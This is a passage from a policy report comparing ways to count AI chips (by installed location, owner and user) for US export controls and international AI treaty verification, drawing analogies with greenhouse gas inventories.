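Governments also need figures for planning, especially for electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate a 10-megawatt data centre with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI. At that rate, a country that installs 50,000 H100s would need about 50 megawatts to run them. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there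 would have to disclose their electricity use and GPU imports.

Some researchers want a treaty that limits the development of the most powerful AI systems. Developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train these systems, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can monitor research or software.

Different purposes require different figures. An electricity planner wants to know how many chips are in the country, whoever owns them. An export control official also wants to know who uses them, and a treaty inspector has to know what they are computing.

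### Owner, host and user

Several companies can have a stake in the same chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, acknowledges this in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). One company may own the data centre and another the chips inside it. Others may guard the building, secure the computers or use the computing power.

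Companies rent computing power over the internet, so a customer can train an AI model on faraway chips without possessing any. Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced American chips have rented them in third countries, including some in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

The steel mill example earlier in this report has a close equivalent with AI chips. A data centre in country B contains 2,000 H100s. A local company owns the chips, and its parent is in country A. Customers in B rent half of the chips, and a company in country C rents the other half.

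| Count | Country A (parent) | Country B (host) | Country C (renter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Residence of the owner | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Headquarters of the parent | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

*Number of chips.*

US chip rules often go by the parent company's headquarters, unlike any of the three emissions counts.

Users are also harder to count than owners. A chip has one location at a time and usually one owner, but it can serve several customers in a day. A full count by user would therefore have to be in chip-hours rather than chips, and would require the cloud companies' customer records.

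### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Since October 2023, US export controls on AI chips have depended on both where the chips are going and where the company receiving them is headquartered. Until November 2026, they required licences for advanced chips going to about 40 countries. They also required licences for chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and other restricted countries, regardless of destination, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

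In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend AI chip export licensing to the whole world with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies. The third was Macau and the 22 countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. All other countries were in the second group, which faced a ceiling on chip imports.

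BIS measured the ceilings in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of its calculations. TPP lets regulators add up chips of different power, much as global warming potentials let inventory compilers add up different gases. An H100 has about 16,000 TPP. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule covered chips with at least 4,800 TPP, and some with as little as 1,600 if they had enough performance for their area. Weaker chips did not count toward the ceilings.

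Each country in the middle group, whatever its size, could receive up to 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A government could double its country's ceiling by making certain commitments to the United States. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its ceiling and refuse them after that.

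Companies could apply for "validated end user" status, which freed them from needing a licence for each order. Those headquartered in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which limited where they could put their computing power, according to LexBlog. Those headquartered anywhere except the restricted countries could apply for national status, which gave them their own allocation in a particular host country. BIS states that chips belonging to companies with either kind of status would not count against the host country's ceiling.

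In the example, the 2,000 chips in country B have about 32 million TPP. They would have used up 4% of B's ceiling if the owner had bought them under ordinary licences, but none of it if the owner had been a validated end user, even though the chips would have been in the same building. A country could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s without reaching its ceiling.

BIS called the ceilings limits on a country's "installed base", but it planned to count exports starting on 1 January 2025, which left out chips already in the country. A count of installed chips would include those, add any smuggled in, and subtract any scrapped or moved abroad.

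Other parts of the rule depended on who owned the chips and how they were used. Its main exception for allies let exporters ship chips without a licence to companies in those countries, but only if the company's headquarters and ultimate parent were also in an allied country or the United States. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) treats the owner of the chips as the recipient. The owner had to promise not to rent the chips without permission to companies from outside the allied group for training certain advanced AI models. Another exception let one owner receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

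The AI Diffusion Rule therefore counted chips mostly by destination country, with exceptions based on the owner's headquarters and a restriction on some users. Companies never had to comply with it. The main compliance date was 15 May 2025, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), and BIS announced that month that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

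### The January 2026 rule on sales to China

Next, under the Trump administration, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse licences for certain chips going to China and Macau. The agency now reviews these applications case by case.

Under one condition in the Federal Register text, a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount it ships to US customers for use in the United States. If US customers receive 1 million chips of one type, China and Macau together can receive up to 500,000.

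This is a count by destination, but unlike the earlier country ceilings, the limit applies to each product separately and rises with American sales. It therefore restricts China's purchases relative to those of the United States without fixing a total. Buyers must also screen their customers to stop unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

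BIS released a much broader rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to data centres that give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

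In the example, the company in country C rents 1,000 H100s, or about 16 million TPP. If C is China, the chips need a licence. If the company rented 700, or about 11 million TPP, this part of the rule would not apply. Splitting the order between two sites would not avoid the requirement, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked and share computing work.

The requirement can also apply long after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs permission from BIS for chips it already has. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence.

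Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS will presume the exporter knows of a prohibited use if the data centre can't or won't provide this information. Even a customer from an unrestricted country can be a problem if it is training AI models for a Chinese company. Exporters have to look beyond the first buyer, as economists do when they trace emissions along a supply chain.

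Smaller data centres can come under an older control. BIS now says that a chip has always been "for" a restricted company if that company remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. If a Chinese company rents 400 of a data centre's 600 H100s, the rented chips are well below 12 million TPP but make up two thirds of the capacity, so the chips need a licence.

The new remote access control has one exemption based on the type of work. Data centres do not need a licence for computing power that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to customers. To use the exemption, data centres must file a report with BIS. They would need a licence for the same chips if the customer switched to training a large language model.

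Location still matters, because the rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks buyers are more likely to pass chips on. Holland & Knight lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

Companies with American headquarters do not need the new licence in the first five countries if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Each report must list the product, its quantity and TPP, the destination, and the parties to the transaction with their ultimate parents. This should give BIS an unusually detailed record, because it combines the chips' location with the owner's nationality. But the reports cover only new transactions, so BIS would need other data to work out how many chips each country has.

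BIS may not have the legal power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously treated renting out computing power as a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026. The rule is in force, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

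### What a treaty would count

Export rules only need to track chips that cross a border or come under American jurisdiction. A treaty limiting AI development would have to cover chips inside the United States and China as well, and each government would want to check the other's figures.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), sets out how this could work. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The report begins with ways to locate chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, chips could exchange signals with servers around the world to confirm where they are. The reply time sets a maximum distance between a chip and a server, although someone who extracted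 the chip's secret key could fake its location.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and a government could hide a data centre. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites, so a limit on the size of each data centre might not prevent a large training run.

After locating the chips, inspectors would check what they are used for. A data centre would record its computing work, and inspectors would verify parts of the record, for instance by rerunning some of the work. They would then check whether the unexplained chip-hours were enough for a prohibited training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can verify 7 million of those, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a training run that needs 1 million, but five such data centres together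 would have enough. This proposal first counts chips at known sites and then counts workloads.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from MIRI, proposes a much stricter site limit. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many universities and small companies as well as the largest AI developers.

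The agreement would also limit the total arithmetic operations in each training run. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would again count by site first, then by workload. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. The site limit would therefore make the largest runs slow to do in secret, but would not stop someone from exceeding the lower limit without approval.

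Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight treaty proposals, including both of MIRI's. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Five require reports on how owners use their computing power, but only three would have inspectors rerun declared work. Two require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. The comparison has no separate category for a registry of owners. These proposals therefore usually count chips by site, with checks on the workload, and a company's nationality matters much less than in US export rules.

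This difference fits each system's purpose. American officials want to keep computing power away from particular companies and governments, so they need to know who is behind a purchase. A treaty that applied to everyone would ban the same training runs whoever carried them out.

Koopmanschap and Barten also examined which parts of these systems would fail first if developers could train dangerous AI with fewer chips. They think governments could keep tracking new chips because the supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest features. The Montreal Protocol also benefited from having few producers to audit.

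Finding chips that are already in use would be harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft sets a limit of 16 chips, which is about 600 times lower. Inspectors would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and governments' own declarations to find a hidden group of chips that small. If governments tracked every new chip, they would only have to search for those sold before the agreement began.

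### How many chips have a known owner or location

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimated how many advanced AI chips exist and who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten summarise the results.

| Owner | Chips (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI identified | 15.7 | 78% |
| China, without a named company | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other known and unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |
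| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

*Figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Epoch AI also looked for the data centres that contain the chips, using permits, company documents and satellite images. It found facilities with 15% of the world total, or about 3 million chips. It searched only for large, visible sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Even so, chips have been much easier to trace to a company (78%) than to a building (15%).

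Emissions figures are easiest to compile by territory, whereas chip figures are easier to compile by company. Outsiders can learn a lot from a few large companies' chip purchases without knowing where those companies installed the chips.

As a result, a ranking of countries by owner would rest on much better evidence than a ranking by host. A researcher who used only the data centres Epoch AI had found could not assign about 17 million chips to a host country. The two rankings could differ considerably, because the large American cloud companies also run data centres abroad. Their chips in Ireland or Malaysia would count towards the United States by owner and towards Ireland or Malaysia by host. In the earlier example, country B goes from 2,000 chips to none when chips are counted by the parent's headquarters instead of by location.

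China's position also depends on how chips are counted. The 1.1 million chips in the table belong to Chinese owners and could be in China or elsewhere. That figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign owners in Southeast Asia, and so would a count of chips installed in China. Only a count by user would include them, and it would require the customer records that BIS now expects exporters to ask for.

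## Do the reasons for territorial counting apply to AI chips?

An installed count assigns an AI chip to the country where it is located, whoever owns or rents it. This is the closest equivalent to counting emissions by territory, and one can give the same three reasons for it. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, and the host state has legal authority over the building and can control what happens there. Writers on AI governance have published arguments about legal authority over data centres and how to check what the centres do. The comparisons with fuel statistics, emission targets and traded electricity are inferences from the climate record.

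### Measurability: counting a stock

A government could update its count of chips every year with one formula:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Suppose country B starts the year with 40,000 chips. It makes none, imports 70,000, exports 8,000 and retires 2,000:

40,000 + 0 + 70,000 − 8,000 − 2,000 = 100,000 chips

Most of these terms also appear in the IPCC's formula for fuel supply and the Montreal Protocol's for CFCs. The important addition is the opening stock. A chip can work for years and move to another country at any time, so each year's mistakes carry over into the next. Fuel burns only once, so a mistake in last year's coal import figures does not affect this year's emissions estimate.

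For example, suppose 5,000 chips leave B every year without anyone recording it, while the recorded imports, exports and retirements stay the same.

| End of year | Recorded stock | Actual stock | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 160,000 | 150,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 220,000 | 205,000 | 15,000 |

If B instead failed to record the same quantity of coal exports each year, its emissions estimate would be too high by the same amount every year. The gases in refrigerators are a closer match for chips because they also stay in equipment for years.

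The error would not show up in the world total. If the missing chips all went to country D, which did not record them either, B's figure would be 15,000 too high and D's would be 15,000 too low, so the sum would still match the number of chips produced.

An error of this size may matter more for chips than for emissions. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips need to be tracked down even if new ones will soon far outnumber them, because the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The 15,000 missing chips are 7% of B's recorded stock in year 3 and would be 1.5% of a stock of 1 million, but in both cases they could do 10.8 million chip-hours of work in 30 days. An error of 1.5% is small for a national emissions total, but under a treaty that bans large training runs, it could be enough to hide a banned run.

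Governments would also have to define when a chip counts as retired, because an owner can unplug a chip, store it and plug it in again a year later. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries subtract chemicals only when someone destroys them by an approved technology. A chip treaty could require proof that retired chips no longer work.

In other ways, chips are easier to count than gases. Few companies make them, manufacturers give them serial numbers, and the largest data centres are easy to spot. Inspectors can also correct the total by counting the chips again, whereas nobody can recount last year's CO2. If inspectors found 205,000 chips in B at the end of year 3, the government could fix its figure at once, although it still would not know where the other 15,000 had gone.

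Published verification plans work much like the formula. Scher and Thiergart would locate chips at a starting date and then monitor them. If governments also tracked every new chip, the opening stock would be the hardest term to measure, and counts for later years would depend mostly on records of production and transfers.

The biggest difference from the climate case is that governments do not yet have the statistics. When the IPCC wrote its guidelines, energy ministries had been recording coal and oil for decades. For AI chips, researchers have had to start from company websites. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins looked up where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered GPUs to customers in October 2023. They found 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) in 39 countries. GPUs were available in 101 of the regions, including 27 in China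 and 22 in the United States.

This ranking shows how little we can learn about the number of chips from a list of their locations. Eight of the American regions offered the H100, the most powerful chip in the survey, and none of the Chinese regions did. Lehdonvirta and colleagues could not find out how many chips any region contained. They interviewed ten experts, three from cloud companies, and none would or could give a number. The companies treat the distribution of their GPUs as highly confidential.

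But a cloud company must know what it has installed in each region, because customers have to choose the region in which their work will run. A host government could require companies to report this, as Malaysia plans to do with GPU imports. International organisations have also started to measure chips by location. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* introduces a working paper on how much public cloud computing for AI is available in each country.

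Measurability therefore gives mixed support to the installed count. Researchers who rely on public information can trace far more chips to a company than to a building, which favours counting by owner. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they cannot see who owns them or who is using them from abroad. An installed count is harder to compile today, but it is the only one of the three that inspectors can check on site.

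### Sovereignty: the host state and the owner's home state

A host state can let inspectors into a data centre, seize the chips or cut off the electricity. No other government can lawfully do any of these things there without the host state's consent. Under Principle 21, states have both rights over and duties for activities within their jurisdiction. The argument from this rule seems to apply to a data centre as well as it does to a steel mill.

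Lehdonvirta and colleagues make a similar case without reference to emissions, arguing that states with AI chips on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI than states without them. A government can write laws that cover computers abroad, but it may struggle to enforce them, and other states may contest them. At home, it could require a data centre to check customers' data and software for legal compliance when they arrive at the centre. This could give some influence to countries that have neither large AI developers nor a market big enough to put pressure on them.

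Physical access matters for a treaty too. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors using current technology need to know where a chip is to verify that nobody is misusing it. Remote checks are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chip's software. Article V of their draft agreement therefore makes each member responsible for the chip clusters within its jurisdiction. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that shutting down a whole facility is a reliable last resort when other checks leave doubts, because the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point.

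However, the host state is rarely the only government with a legal claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it also has jurisdiction over its citizens and companies when they act abroad. The home state of a data centre's operator and the countries whose citizens' data it stores can therefore also make demands on the company. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data held in other countries.

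To find out how often these claims might overlap, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Companies from the host country operated projects with only 11% of the investment. The researchers then combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

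0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

On this rough calculation, the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity, 54% by location and another 22% through American operators abroad. The data stop in autumn 2024, and investment is an imperfect measure of capacity. The researchers warn that missing information about Chinese projects could make the result too high. It could also be too low, because they found no operator for 36% of the investment. If American companies operated the same share of that portion as of the rest, the figure would be close to 90%.

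A country can have a legal claim without having control. Richardson and colleagues say control depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and existing agreements between governments. They expect the United States would usually have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

The value to a treaty of counting chips where they are installed therefore depends on which countries have joined. Suppose a firm from country A runs a data centre in country B and keeps the records of its customers' work at its headquarters in A. If both countries are members, B can admit inspectors and A can order the firm to give them the records. If only B is a member, inspectors can still enter and count the chips, but A might forbid the firm to share its records. B could then cut the power, but it would not know what the chips had computed. If only A is a member, it can order the firm to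 stop a training run, but it cannot send inspectors into B, and B could seize the chips and continue the run.

The host state's cooperation is thus essential for access and for stopping work by force, while the home state's cooperation is often needed for information. Unlike Russia and Ukraine in Crimea, A and B can agree about their border and still both have valid claims over the same chips. Both can also report the chips without harm, as long as nobody adds the reports together.

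Governments that want "digital sovereignty" already don't consider location enough. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty, which combine requirements for European ownership and for infrastructure in Europe, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* quotes researchers who reserve the highest level for countries whose data centres are on their own territory and run by domestically owned cloud companies. Only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify under this definition.

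These definitions concern a country's independence, but an inventory has to establish which government can account for what is on a given territory. A country that hosts only foreign-owned data centres may depend heavily on foreign companies but still be able to let inspectors in.

### Control: who decides what the chips compute

Suppose country B hosts 100,000 chips. A firm from country A owns 60,000 of them, and companies from B own the other 40,000. Users in country C rent 50,000, and users in B use the rest. Country B's count is then 100,000 by location, 40,000 by ownership and 50,000 by use.

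| Count | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Owner | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

*Number of chips, with owners assigned to the country of their parent company.*

Each of the three countries has some control. B decides whether the data centre gets a building permit, electricity and permission to import chips. It can also make the operator check who its customers are. The firm from A decides which customers to accept and on what terms, and it can cut them off. The users in C decide which programs to run.

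A government can usually limit the harm from emissions by controlling their source. A power station that burns 1 million tonnes of coal emits about the same amount of CO2 whoever buys the electricity. The harm from an AI chip, however, depends on its use. The same 10,000 chips could recommend films to customers or train a model that a treaty prohibits, and their number and location would be the same in both cases. This difference is probably the weakest point in the analogy between chips and emissions.

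It also limits what a government can achieve with country-based chip restrictions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that US export controls block harmless uses along with the military ones they are meant to stop. They suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could protect national security with fewer blanket bans.

Supporters of an installed count can reply that a program has to run somewhere, so the number of chips in a country limits how much computing users can do there. The host state can also regulate use indirectly by making the operator responsible for it, much as it makes a power company responsible for pollution. To regulate use, though, the host would still rely on the operator's knowledge of its customers.

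That knowledge may not be enough if a customer uses several countries at once. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 40 million chip-hours. A developer in C rents 50,000 chips in B and another 50,000 in D for 30 days, and connects the two sites to train a single model. Each host country sees a permitted run of 36 million chip-hours, but the total is 72 million. Greenhouse gas emissions don't raise this problem, because the effects of two power stations add up and each country can report its own.

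A's government, by contrast, could regulate the firm's data centres in B, D and everywhere else by imposing duties on the firm itself. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier proposals for such duties, under which data centre operators would keep records, verify what AI companies claim about their use of computing power and enforce regulations. Enforcement abroad is harder, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues say, but may be less so when the company's managers and bank accounts are at home.

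### What the 1996 questions suggest

The first questions on the climate secretariat's 1996 list were whether a government could control the emissions assigned to it and whether the data could be precise enough. One can ask the same questions about AI chips. Traded electricity is the closest parallel in the climate record.

When a power station exports electricity or AI chips serve foreign customers, the equipment is in one country and the benefit goes to customers in another. The "generator option" leaves a power station's emissions with the country it is in, which corresponds to counting chips where they are installed. The "bilateral agreement option" uses the exporter's data to move emissions to the importing country, which corresponds to counting chips by user.

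For electricity, the question of control pointed to the generating country, because a household across the border had no say in whether a coal plant or a dam supplied its power. But a customer who rents chips abroad chooses exactly what the chips do. The importing country's government may therefore have more relevant control over rented chips than over imported electricity, since it can forbid its own companies to train certain models anywhere.

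The data also differ, because computing power does not mix on a grid as electricity does. A cloud company has to direct each job to particular chips and bill someone for it, so it could assign chip-hours to customers without choosing between average and actual sources. This removes one of the main technical objections to the bilateral option.

There are other objections to counting chips by customer. The paying customer may be working for someone else, customers can change from hour to hour, and cloud companies and their clients have commercial reasons to keep the records private. A government that wanted only a yearly figure for chips on its territory could avoid these problems.

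The UNFCCC secretariat's notes on shipping show the problem with assigning emissions by owner. The secretariat observed that a ship could belong to a company in one country whose own owners were in other countries. The ship could be registered in another country and have a manager and crew from still others, while charterers and sub-charterers elsewhere paid for the voyage. A data centre can involve a similar chain of landlords, chip owners, cloud companies and resellers.

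The secretariat did see an advantage in assigning aviation emissions to the airline's country, which might be well placed to make the airline use less fuel worldwide. Similarly, A might be well placed to influence how its firm uses its chips worldwide. But the secretariat also warned that it would become harder to tell which country an airline belonged to when companies merged, relocated or changed their leases. If a company from D bought A's firm, 60,000 chips would move from A's total to D's, even though they were all still in the same building in B.

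The installed count also does well on the 1996 question about complete coverage. Unlike ships and aircraft on the high seas, nearly all AI chips are in buildings on some country's land, so governments would need a special rule only for chips in transit. The count does less well on fairness, because B would have to account for 100,000 chips, half of which don't serve its own users, although it might gain tax revenue and jobs from hosting them.

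### Verification and responsibility

These arguments conflict partly because governments might count chips for two purposes. One is to verify that chips are where a government says they are and that their users are doing what they declared. The other is to decide which country is responsible for the chips, for instance by giving each country a quota.

Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, inspectors checking declared work would have to confirm that companies produced their AI models as they claim and that the models have the required properties. Inspectors would also have to rule out undeclared work by accounting for the use of all known data centres and checking for hidden ones. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it would leave out most small users.

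Location matters for nearly all of these tasks. Inspectors need an address to visit, and searching for hidden data centres means finding out where they are. Some of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe would have to be installed beside the chips to record the data passing between them or the power they use. All three reasons for territorial counting favour the installed count here, although a host state cannot discover everything by itself.

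None of this settles which country should be responsible. Suppose a treaty allowed countries A, B and C 55,000 chips each. If the treaty counted chips by where they are installed, B would be 45,000 over its limit. If it counted by owner, A would be 5,000 over and B would comply. If it counted by user, all three would comply. The total is 100,000 chips in every case, and inspectors could have verified each count. The choice of count changes which government is in breach, as in the Kyoto Protocol.

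It would also change how governments responded. Under a quota for installed chips, the firm from A could ship 45,000 chips to a country with room under its limit, and the users in C could keep renting them over the internet. B would then comply, but the world would have the same amount of computing. If the new host were outside the treaty, the move would resemble carbon leakage, and inspectors would also lose access to the chips. Under a quota by owner, A could comply if its firm sold 5,000 chips to a foreign company without moving them.

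Counting by user would put the limit on the people who decide what to compute, but it would be the hardest method to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals it reviews all depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough for governments to use. This technology includes meters on the chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Until it is reliable, a quota by user would depend largely on what cloud companies and their customers declared, a weakness similar to that of a consumption-based emissions target.

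Not every treaty would need national quotas. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same limits on training runs everywhere, so inspectors would have to know whether a run was legal but not which country's allowance it used. Each government could then be responsible for what it is able to do. The host country would be responsible for access to the site, and the home states of the owner and the user would be responsible for their companies' conduct. A rule has to settle which country each chip counts toward only when it sets a ceiling for each country, as the AI Diffusion Rule did.

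### A second record of owners and users

Governments can use more than one count. In its 1996 note on methods, the UNFCCC secretariat assumed that all countries should use one agreed method and that a country with special needs could also keep a parallel account. Denmark's adjusted figures for traded electricity were such an account. A chip inventory could likewise use the installed count as its official total and list owners and users separately.

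For each site, the register might give the number and type of chips, the company that owns them, that company's ultimate parent, and any customer that used more than a certain number of chip-hours. The US government already requires reports on some chip sales that give both the destination and the parties' parent companies. The extra information would be reported separately from the national total, as emissions from fuel for international ships are.

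A record of owners would help catch errors in the stock. Suppose B reports that firms from A own 60,000 chips on its territory, but those firms tell their own government that they have 68,000 there. The 8,000 difference could come from theft, a late delivery, a sale that only one side recorded or a false report. The comparison would help inspectors decide where to look, although it would not identify the cause. It would also be more independent than many checks on emissions, because two governments would have collected the figures from different sources. In the stock example, it could reveal the yearly loss of 5,000 chips if the owners' records were more accurate than B's.

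A record of users would help reveal split training runs. B and D would each report 36 million chip-hours for the same developer in C, and adding the two figures would give the full 72 million. This would work only if both hosts identified the developer in the same way. A developer that rented through two companies would appear as two customers unless the cloud companies had to find out who was behind each customer.

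Such a record would be much more sensitive than a count of chips because it could reveal which companies were preparing a new AI model and how large it would be. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They recommend techniques that let inspectors check claims without seeing the underlying data, though some of these still need years of development. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

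Inspectors could confirm the number of chips at a declared site by counting them, but figures on who uses the chips would depend on company records that few outsiders could check. Governments could publish these less certain figures without basing penalties on them, as with consumption-based emissions estimates.
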